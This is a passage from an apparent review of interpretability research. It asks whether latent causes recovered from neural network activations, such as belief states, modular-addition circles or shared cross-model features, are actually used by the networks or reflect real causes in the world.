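The token's log-odds can't exceed log 9, or about 2.2, however certain z becomes, so they aren't linear in the log-odds of z. The regularity condition excludes this example by requiring tokens to reveal less and less about the concepts as the uncertainty shrinks. The condition lets the proof drop an error term, because a small difference between tokens multiplied by a large log-probability still goes to zero. But the term that the proof keeps, which contains the log-posteriors, is also such a product, so it goes to zero by the same lemma. The proof therefore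 doesn't show that the part it keeps is larger than the part it drops.

Liu and colleagues tested the entropy condition on 27 concepts using pairs of words such as "actor" and "actress". They trained a linear classifier for each concept and measured how uncertain its predictions were. In Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the entropy was mostly below 0.15 bits per concept. This is weak support for the condition, because each word in such a pair makes the concept obvious, whereas a half-finished sentence may not. The theorem also concerns the entropy of all the concepts together, which would be 2.7 bits if the 27 concepts were independent and each had an entropy of 0.1 bits.

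### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Concept component analysis might work even if the proof that inspired it has gaps. It trains an autoencoder whose encoder is linear apart from a normalisation step. Each code represents the log-posterior of a concept, which is zero when the concept is certainly present. An ordinary sparsity penalty pushes codes towards zero, so it would favour solutions in which every concept is present. Liu and colleagues instead penalise a smooth substitute for the exponential of each code, to favour solutions in which few concepts are probable.

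They compared the method with three kinds of sparse autoencoder, using 32,768 entries in every dictionary. For each of the 27 concepts, they trained a linear classifier on the word pairs, matched its output to one dictionary entry and calculated the correlation. The table gives the average for their preferred version and for the best of the sparse autoencoders:

| Pythia model | Concept component analysis | Best sparse autoencoder |
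| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.647 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.796 | 0.741 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.807 | 0.761 |

On artificial data with five known concepts, the correlations were 0.813 and 0.635. Other comparisons were less clear. One kind of sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations of Gemma and Qwen models with about half the error, but an advantage in learning 113 classification tasks from few examples was not statistically significant.

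The correlations measure agreement with a linear classifier, since nobody knows the true posteriors for real text. A method could score well by finding the same directions as the classifier, even if the activations along them aren't log-posteriors. The results are a reason to try the method, but they don't confirm the theorem.

### Tracking a hidden state

Researchers can calculate the true posterior if they generate the text themselves. They usually do this with a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. Its states are S₀, S₁ and S_R, each named for what it emits.

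Someone who starts reading at an unknown point should give each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. S₀ always emits 0 and leads to S₁, while S_R emits 0 half the time and leads to S₀. The probabilities are now 2/3 for S₁ and 1/3 for S₀. In general, if η is the current list of probabilities and the token x arrives, the new list is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾/(ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits x and leads to state j. The 1 is a column of ones, so the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The list η is called a belief state. The tokens so far determine it exactly, even though the process is random.

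Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the tokens after it. After 01, the process must be in S_R, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After 10, the process is equally likely to be in S₀ or S₁, which gives the same odds. If the next token is 0 in both cases, the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case (after 010) and 1 in the second (after 100).

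To see whether networks represent belief states, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer reproduced the fractal closely. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

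In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief states, so the process can't show whether the network represents more than those probabilities. The researchers therefore also used a process that emits two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31 per cent for distances between next-token predictions. The full pattern appeared in all the layers taken together, but not in any single layer. The last layer can merge belief states with the same next-token predictions, since the readout uses it only to predict the next token.

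These experiments recover probabilities with a linear map, whereas Liu and colleagues' theorem concerns log-probabilities. The two are hard to tell apart near even odds, where a probability is roughly 1/2 plus a quarter of the log-odds. A network can also represent both. With three tokens, the softmax requires two directions for log-ratios of next-token probabilities, and the loss allows the Mess3 network to represent the probabilities themselves in the remaining 62. The network doesn't have to represent them linearly, though. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR process perfectly without a linear representation of its belief states.

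### Different processes with the same predictive states

A network trained on 01R text, where R is the random bit, never receives the hidden states, and a different set of states could have produced the same text. One such set replaces S_R with two states, one that always emits 0 and one that always emits 1, and S₁ leads to each half the time. This new process chooses the bit one step before emitting it, while the original chooses it at the moment of emission. Every string of tokens has the same probability under both processes.

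The two processes have the same predictive states. A predictive state is a set of histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that computational mechanics, the theory behind these experiments, calls these causal states, although their definition involves only prediction and no interventions.

Probing a network can't show whether the three-state or the four-state process produced its text. No history makes one of the two states that replace S_R more likely than the other, so each always has half the probability that S_R had. The four-state beliefs are therefore a fixed linear function of the three-state beliefs, so a linear map that recovers one set from the activations can be converted into a map that recovers the other. A researcher could claim to have found a hidden state that stores the bit in advance, and the fit would be perfect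 even if no such state existed.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, remove this kind of redundancy by treating two belief vectors as equal if they give the same probabilities for every future. This leaves the smallest description that predicts as well as possible. They call the points in this description predictive vectors, because in general the points needn't be probabilities of hidden states.

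No hidden Markov process with finitely many states can generate the Bloch Walk process, but one quantum bit can, and so can an ordinary computer that updates a vector of three real numbers. The researchers trained transformers and other networks on this process, on Mess3, and on a process that no finite quantum system can generate. In each case, a linear map recovered the smallest description, with an R² between 0.99 and 1.00 for the angles between predictive vectors. For the two processes without a finite classical generator, classical approximations reached only 0.36 to 0.56. The training text came from a classical computer, so these results do not show that the networks discovered a quantum bit in the world.

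### Beliefs about separate causes

If the text depends on several hidden processes, a network might represent a belief about each one or a single belief about all their combinations. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues compared the two possibilities in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). They ran five independent processes in parallel and merged their outputs into one token, whose label did not reveal the five parts. Separate beliefs vary in 10 dimensions, whereas a joint belief can vary in 242. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variation in a transformer's activations, and the subspaces for different processes were nearly perpendicular.

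The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on one another even though the processes stayed independent. If a token doesn't fit what one process was expected to do, it is more likely to be a random replacement and so is weaker evidence about the other four. Keeping a separate belief about each process loses some accuracy because it ignores this connection. The transformers nevertheless began by using about ten dimensions at every noise level. They stayed close to that number when 20 per cent of tokens were at risk of replacement, but later used more dimensions when there was more noise.

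A network can therefore represent causes separately instead of representing the exact posterior, at least for a while. This is encouraging for finding causes one at a time, but the result comes from artificial processes whose outputs combine neatly into tokens. In these processes, the belief about each part also corresponds one to one with the prediction of that part's next output, so the experiment doesn't distinguish beliefs about hidden states from predictions.

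### Belief states in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on hidden Markov processes. They gave the models 20,000 letters from each of 40 such processes, chosen for their interesting belief states. By the last 5,000 letters, the models' predictions had stopped improving. A linear map from the best layer then recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

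A good fit can be misleading, because it is easy to fit a few numbers using thousands of activations. One control used activations from sequences in which every letter was independent of the others to predict the belief states that the original process would assign to the same letters. The fit was still surprisingly good for three of the four families of processes. In most cases, though, the fit was better for sequences from the original process, and the activations usually carried more information about belief states than next-token probabilities could provide.

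Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations for the last ten letters to match a different belief state. Edits in the final third of the layers shifted the model's predictions towards those the new belief state implies, while inserting a random belief state didn't. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so every such edit changes those probabilities too. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions.

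There is much less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search of pretrained language models for groups of dictionary entries that behave like belief states. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models encode posteriors along structured surfaces in activation space, but its results are limited to numerical tasks, where the possible answers have a natural order.

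### What next-token accuracy leaves undetermined

According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a transformer that minimises next-token loss must represent the probabilities of the entire future. A theorem establishes this for recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward and lose any information it omits. For example, such a network must distinguish the history 01 from 10, or it will mispredict one token later. A transformer can instead look back at the earlier tokens. The 2024 belief-state paper therefore presents the claim about transformers as a hypothesis, and only for all the layers taken together.

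Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, defines a predictive sufficient summary of the past as one that determines the probabilities of the next token. For 01R text, the single number p(next token = 1) qualifies, although it is the same after 01 and after 10, where the belief states differ. Perfect next-token prediction therefore requires less information at each position than a belief state contains.

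As in the theorems for invertible generators, accurate predictions do not determine the activation's coordinates or anything in directions that the readout ignores. Hong describes a state with two parts, T and s, where T determines the next token and s takes a random step of average squared size ρ each time a token arrives. The readout uses only T, so its predictions can be perfect. But suppose we run the state forward without reading new tokens, as some recent systems do to let a model compute before it answers. The best forecast is that s stays where it is, and its average squared error after H steps is Hρ. With ρ = 1, the error after eight steps is 8, even though s does not affect the next-token loss.

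## Does finding a latent cause in activations show that the network uses it?

The claim that a network computes with some latent cause z, such as the number on a die, often rests on an argument like this:

1. z is one of the causes that generated the data.
2. A method recovers z from the activation h.
3. The recovered variable is unique, up to reordering and a change of scale.
4. Therefore the network computes with z.

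The first three statements cover the generator, the layers up to h and the recovery method, but not the layers after h, which turn h into an output. If we replaced those later layers with ones that ignore h and always output 7, the three statements would still be true but the conclusion would be false. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the network's output depends on the part of h that carries z. Joshi and colleagues concede that a feature uniquely recovered under their theorem for shift autoencoders may still play no part in the model's computation.

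The theorems about training are a partial exception. They recover the part of the last activation that the readout multiplies, not the component v that it ignores, so they also show that the network uses what they recover at that layer. To show this for an earlier layer, a researcher has to examine the later weights, or change h and run the rest of the network.

### Decoding random labels

Much of the early evidence about what language models represent came from linear probes and small neural network probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that a high probe score might mean little. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags.

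| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

ELMo can't have been using the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after its training. A large probe could still predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in the last column selectivity and recommend probes with high selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity can also give a different result from comparing them by accuracy. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate on real tags than one on its second layer, but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

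*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind this control. Its probe, which reads out a property by prompting the model, reached 74 per cent on random tags, although other tests suggested that it was unusually selective. The paper proposes that this happened because the activations may contain the random labels. If an activation identifies the word, it also determines any label that depends only on the word.

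Selectivity remains a standard baseline, and Barez and colleagues include it in their 2026 survey. It helps distinguish what a probe learned from what was easy to read in the activations. But a property could be easy to read, with high selectivity, and still not affect the output.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) tested use more directly. They removed a property from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how well BERT still predicted words. To remove information about parts of speech, for example, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did much better than guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

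Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly. (The input included the words themselves, which made this easy.)

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
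| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe identified the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing, which was right 59 per cent of the time, yet removing this information did not harm the network's performance. Of the six properties studied, grammatical relations were the hardest to decode, and removing them did the most damage. Across all six, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

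The original test for grammatical relations deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, and deleting as many random directions was nearly as destructive. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with more precise methods that delete about one direction per class. When they removed grammatical relations with one of these methods, LEACE, word prediction accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 86.8 per cent, while deleting random directions left it at 93.7. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations when it predicts words, but much less than the original figures suggested.

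They didn't retest phrase boundaries because the data weren't available. The original procedure tends to remove too much, which would exaggerate any damage, so finding no damage is fairly good evidence that the last step of word prediction didn't need this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. The information may also matter slightly in BERT's usual task, where the input hides the words to be predicted. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy there from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2.

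A test can also remove too little. Many researchers delete only the direction that a probe found, and treat a small effect as evidence that the network doesn't use the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem with an activation that stores the property y twice, h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first number, deleting it leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the later layers use only the second number, the deletion has no effect on them, although they depend entirely on y.

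Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe recovered essentially the original accuracy in every case examined. When Jiang instead deleted directions until linear probes failed, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. In these tasks, the networks had to use the probed variable somewhere, because it was also the answer they were trained to give. This makes the experiment a good test of deletion methods, and deleting a single direction failed it. Deleting directions until linear probes fail can still miss a copy that the network encodes nonlinearly.

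Another useful control is a second network that lacks the supposed mechanism. Coconut is a recent model that reasons by feeding activations back into itself instead of writing out intermediate steps. Earlier researchers decoded in it what looked like a search through several paths of a graph at once. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a model with the same training schedule but no feedback. Skipping Coconut's internal steps hardly changed its accuracy on the graph task (from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent) but reduced its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent. The same kind of activation can therefore matter for one task and not for another.

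### Removing single dictionary entries

A sparse autoencoder offers much smaller units to remove. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose the simplest kind, entries that respond to one word and its variants. They subtracted each entry's contribution from the activation wherever that entry was active, and measured the change in the model's score for that word as the next token. They compared this with the effect of removing other entries of similar strength.

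Removing the single-word entries lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across several models and autoencoders. This supports the view that a network uses the features found in its activations, at least in a simple case. But the effects were often small. For entries that stood for ordinary nouns, which made up about half the sample, the average drop was 0.06, and only 13 per cent changed the score by more than 0.1. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, and 58 per cent changed the score by more than 0.1.

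Cho and colleagues call these entries causally necessary, but their test shows only that the entries contribute more than the controls. They also ranked candidate next words directly from the edited layer and checked how far each word fell. With one family of autoencoders, LlamaScope, 96 to 98 per cent of words stayed within twice their previous rank. With another, GemmaScope, 62 to 71 per cent did in two of the three models tested. LlamaScope and GemmaScope are for different language models, so differences between the models might explain this gap.

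A better comparison matched entries for the same word from two autoencoders trained on the same model. Removing one autoencoder's entry still disturbed later layers more than removing the other's. Since the network was the same, the difference must come from how each autoencoder divides up the activation. An effect on the output shows that the deleted vector matters, but not that the network uses it as a unit.

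How strongly an entry activates is also a poor guide to its influence. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied questions that a Gemma model answered correctly. They estimated each entry's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with it. Removing the most influential entry left 80 per cent of the answers correct, compared with 95 per cent for the most active entry. When they removed half as many entries as were active, 98 per cent of the answers stayed correct if those entries were the least influential, but only 31 per cent did if they were the most influential.

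### Modular addition

We don't know the causes of language data, so it is hard to compare them with what the network computes. Modular addition avoids this problem because two known integers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, determine the answer, which is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 10 + 3 = 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of all pairs with p = 113. It first memorised those pairs and much later learned to answer the others. The trained network turns each number into points on several circles,

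a → (cos wₖa, sin wₖa), with wₖ = 2πk/p

and does the same for b. The whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. The middle of the network combines the points using the identities

cos wₖ(a + b) = cos wₖa cos wₖb − sin wₖa sin wₖb

sin wₖ(a + b) = sin wₖa cos wₖb + cos wₖa sin wₖb

The readout then gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cos wₖ(a + b − c) over the frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the right answer, and the terms tend to cancel for wrong answers.

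This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved performance. A sixth frequency was clearly present where the numbers enter the network, but later layers barely used it. A researcher who looked only at that first step would have found six features of the same kind and could not have told that one of them hardly mattered.

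Because p is prime, no two sums share a point on any of the five circles, so each circle alone determines the sum. In the terms of the identifiability theorems, the network has recovered the sum up to an invertible map five times over. Yet a linear probe that treats the sum as a number from 0 to 112 would miss it almost completely. If all sums are equally common, the best linear combination of the ten sines and cosines explains only about 0.6 per cent of the variation in the sum, because the waves rise and fall at least 14 times while the number rises once. A linear classifier with 113 separate answers would do very well, as the network's own readout does. So whether a probe finds the sum depends on whether the researcher treats it as a number or as 113 separate classes.

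The data don't explain why the network uses frequency 14 rather than another. If we multiply every number by 2, modulo p, the addition table stays the same, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but a wave of frequency 14 in the new labels has frequency 28 in the old ones. Other multipliers turn 14 into any other frequency, so no analysis of the complete table could single it out. The frequency must come from the network's random starting weights and the details of training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features of two-layer networks to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the starting weights give some frequencies an advantage.

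### Two algorithms for the same sum

Even the circles don't determine the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that place the numbers on circles but don't multiply sines and cosines as Nanda's network (the Clock) does. They average the points for a and b instead. The horizontal coordinate of the average is

(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

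and the vertical coordinate is the same with a sine in place of the last cosine. All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network finds the answer by working out which line the average is on. The lines divide the circle into slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm.

The average lies close to the centre when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. A Pizza network makes up for this by combining several circles. A network trained with p = 59 answered 33 per cent of the pairs correctly with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

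The two algorithms give the answer c different scores:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c)

Zhong and colleagues suspected that a network that gave all positions equal attention used the Pizza algorithm. When they isolated single circles in it, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention, which makes multiplication easier, behaved like the Clock algorithm.

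Both networks contain enough information to recover a, b and their sum, so recovering these causes can't show which algorithm a network uses. The difference a − b distinguishes the algorithms because it controls how confident a Pizza network is, although it has no role in producing the right answer. The Pizza network also contained three extra circles that remained visible in its first step but contributed little to its predictions. On their own, these circles gave the right answer 17 per cent of the time.

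*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of a more general one, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that you can identify any number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. A prime modulus p has no smaller factors to use this way, but a wave can approximate one. With p = 59 and frequency 15, the wave repeats every 59/15, or about 3.9, steps, so a neuron that follows it and responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below. Each frequency limits the answer to a roughly evenly spaced set of numbers, and several frequencies together leave only one.

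On this account, Clock and Pizza networks share an algorithm at a general level and differ in how they carry it out. That seems right, but the difference still matters for predicting which pairs a damaged network will get wrong, because Pizza networks have trouble with opposite numbers. Even the general account describes sets of evenly spaced numbers, which aren't among the causes of the data.

### Good predictions from other variables

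A network might predict its data almost perfectly without organising its computation around the variables that a scientist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict the planets' positions. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a short formula that matched its outputs. The search returned complicated formulas with no physical meaning instead of Newton's inverse-square law, and the formulas differed between samples of solar systems.

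Their reasoning is that a network built around Newtonian variables should easily learn a new task involving those variables, and in a way that generalises. This one seemed to rely on shortcuts that worked for positions but didn't carry over to forces. But the extra training tests what the network can easily learn next, which isn't quite the same as what it was already computing. A planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse, so a network could correctly predict its path from the geometry, as Kepler did, without representing a force.

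*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs are nearly identical. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the others conventionally to reproduce the same pictures. Changing one weight in the evolved network that draws a skull opens and closes the mouth, whereas changing single weights in the conventionally trained copy mostly distorts the picture without regard to its parts. They call the copy's kind of representation fractured and entangled, and suggest that large models may have it too.

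The experiment is clear evidence that very different internals can produce the same output, but it is weaker evidence about large models. The conventional networks learned from one picture, so the mouth's position never varied and nothing in their training data favoured representing it separately. The evolved networks had ancestors that drew other pictures, and people may have favoured those that changed in meaningful ways. A model trained on millions of faces has data about how mouths vary, and whether it still learns fractured representations has to be tested separately.

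### When interventions match the causal model

The inference from recovery to use is most convincing when a researcher can change the recovered variable and correctly predict what the network will do. Geiger and colleagues make this precise with two maps. The map τ translates a complete state of the network into values of the variables in a simpler causal model, and ω translates an edit of the network into an edit of that model. The simpler model is an exact description if, for every allowed edit i,

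τ(state of the network after i) = state of the causal model after ω(i)

In practice, researchers use interchange interventions and count how often the output agrees with the causal model.

Identifiability theorems could make this test stronger. The test is too easy to pass if the alignment map is flexible enough. But if a theorem fixes the recovered variables before anyone looks at the outputs, the researcher can't adjust the map to make the edits succeed. Correct predictions about new edits would then be good evidence that the output depends on these variables as the causal model describes.

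Even so, the evidence may not show how the network reached its answer. For example, the spot counter that looked like an adder might have a layer that holds the spot count T and the left die's number L, with later layers ignoring L. The dice are independent and T is their sum, so linear ICA can recover each die's number from T and L. Every premise of the original argument holds, and edits to the recovered numbers change the output exactly as addition predicts, although the network never adds them.

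Editing an earlier layer would reveal this. A network that adds the dice represents the separate numbers in some layer before it computes the total, and changing one of them there changes the total. In the spot counter, changing an early copy of L does not change T. The best evidence therefore comes from edits at each step of the proposed algorithm. The account of the Clock network is convincing partly because it covers the whole path from the embedding to the readout, and because removing the key frequencies has the predicted effect.

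Modular addition also shows that a causal model of the data can't always predict the effect of changing a network's activations. To change a into another number inside the Clock network, a researcher has to move its point on all five circles. Moving it on only one produces a combination of positions that matches no value of a. If the circles have equal weight, the score of the right answer then falls from 5 to between 3 and 5. A researcher can predict this drop from the network's algorithm but not from the causal model of the data, which has no variable for a single circle.

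### Claims and their evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which distinguishes association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a chatbot's refusal to answer harmful requests:

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | A probe can predict refusal from this layer | Activations from prompts that the model refused or answered |
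| Intervention | Editing this layer changes how often the model refuses | Edits on a set of test prompts |
| Counterfactual | For this harmful prompt, which the model answered, a given edit would have made it refuse | The outcome of that edit for the same prompt, with everything else held fixed |

Evidence for one type of claim doesn't by itself support a claim of the next type. A layer's activations might predict refusal only because an earlier layer influences both them and the output. Even if editing the activations causes refusals, the model may normally refuse by another route.

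Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for edits to raw activations. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one vector changed, using the same random seed if necessary, and observe the result. Their worry is more reasonable for claims about concepts. To ask what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmful, a researcher has to decide which other properties of the activation stay the same, as the dice example illustrates.

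They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the type of evidence behind each. The wording of 53.5 per cent could suggest a stronger type of claim than the method supported. Most of these were one step too strong, typically when a paper had edited activations and then wrote that a component "encodes" something or that it had found "the circuit". The gap was two steps in 12.4 per cent of claims, for example when a paper used only a probe but wrote that the model encodes a concept. Gaps were about as common in the rest of the papers as in the abstracts, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain them.

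The figure depends on how one reads words such as "encodes" and "represents". Joshi and colleagues count these as counterfactual language, although many researchers use them to mean only that a probe can read something from the activations. When they excluded gaps that rested on wording conventions alone, the share fell to 47 per cent. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation, and seven language models agreed moderately on how strongly each claim was worded (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample was not a formally balanced selection of the field. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable, since it measures only what a reader might take the wording to mean.

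## Do features shared by many networks reveal causes in the world?

We can infer a cause in the world from a feature that many networks share only if the world explains their agreement better than other things they share, such as their training data. Suppose that a hundred networks, trained separately on photographs of dice, all contain a unit that tracks the number on the left die. They are unlikely to have all learned this feature by chance, which suggests that there really was a left die. But if all hundred counted spots instead, they would agree just as well on the total, which isn't one of the causes of the photographs.

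### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known version of this inference in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Events in the world, Z, produce both images and text, so a network that learns enough from either should end up representing Z. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Huh and colleagues also relate their idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

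Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the nearest neighbours of the image in the vision model's activations and of the caption in the language model's activations, then calculated the fraction that the two sets shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more. Their explanations include that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one.

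Even perfect agreement on this measure wouldn't show that the networks' units represent the causes separately. Rotating a network's activations doesn't change the similarity of any two items, so the measure can't distinguish a network with one unit for each die from a network whose units hold the sum and the difference of the two dice.

It is also unclear what the networks should converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align across kinds of data but objects that the probability distribution of Z isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a more precise version, in which one latent space produces each kind of data through a separate generator, and training inverts the generators. It adds that most recent methods for aligning representations and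 extracting concepts implicitly assume this, in which case their results can't be independent evidence for it.

### What else networks have in common

The most obvious rival explanation is that the networks learned from shared data. If many websites link star signs with personality, separately trained language models can all learn the link. Their agreement would be evidence about what astrologers write, not about how birth dates affect people. Captions and photographs are also connected more directly than by coming from the same world, since people usually write a caption after looking at the picture.

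Convergence also can't distinguish between causes that would produce the same data. Networks trained on the text that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit could all compute the same features, whether the three-state or the four-state process produced it.

Shared architecture can't explain all of the similarity, because the 78 vision models had varied architectures. It is harder to rule out in the comparisons with language models, because many of them use DINOv2 as the vision model, and it is a transformer like the language models.

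The training objective can also decide how far networks agree. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyse a simplified model in which two networks learn to recognise items that belong together, but with different loss functions. With enough data, one network recovers the squared distance D between any two items, while the other represents it as

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a fixed parameter. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Larger distances stay larger, so both networks find the same nearest neighbours, but they disagree about the distances themselves. Two networks with the same loss function would agree about the distances too. Agreement on distances might therefore come from a shared objective, and disagreement doesn't show that the networks learned about different worlds.

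The details of training also matter. For linear autoencoders, which compress and rebuild their input using only linear maps, Shi and colleagues prove that training runs that start from different random weights can keep different geometries however much data they receive. Adding weight decay removes the difference.

Landau and Keren (2026) conclude in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the evidence for convergence doesn't show that networks are approaching reality itself. Networks that learn from a lot of data may end up alike simply because the same structures are useful to all of them.

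### How much the networks agree

Some of the apparent agreement may come from the measures of similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked this by shuffling the captions, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the expected overlap is only 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The chance level is higher for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities at once on a scale from 0 to 1. For n items it is

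√(d₁d₂)/(n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two layers. For 1,024 items, this is about 0.10 if each layer has 100 effective dimensions and 0.39 if each has 400. Wider networks can therefore look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Deeper networks have a similar advantage, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match.

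Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeating the comparison, including the search for the best layers, with shuffled captions. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They propose the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are close together but not on the overall geometry.

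The correction may hide a real trend. Its size tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best, so it can subtract too much from larger models. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared the middle layers or the last layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend in CKA kept its sign after correction. It therefore remains open whether networks converge on the overall geometry.

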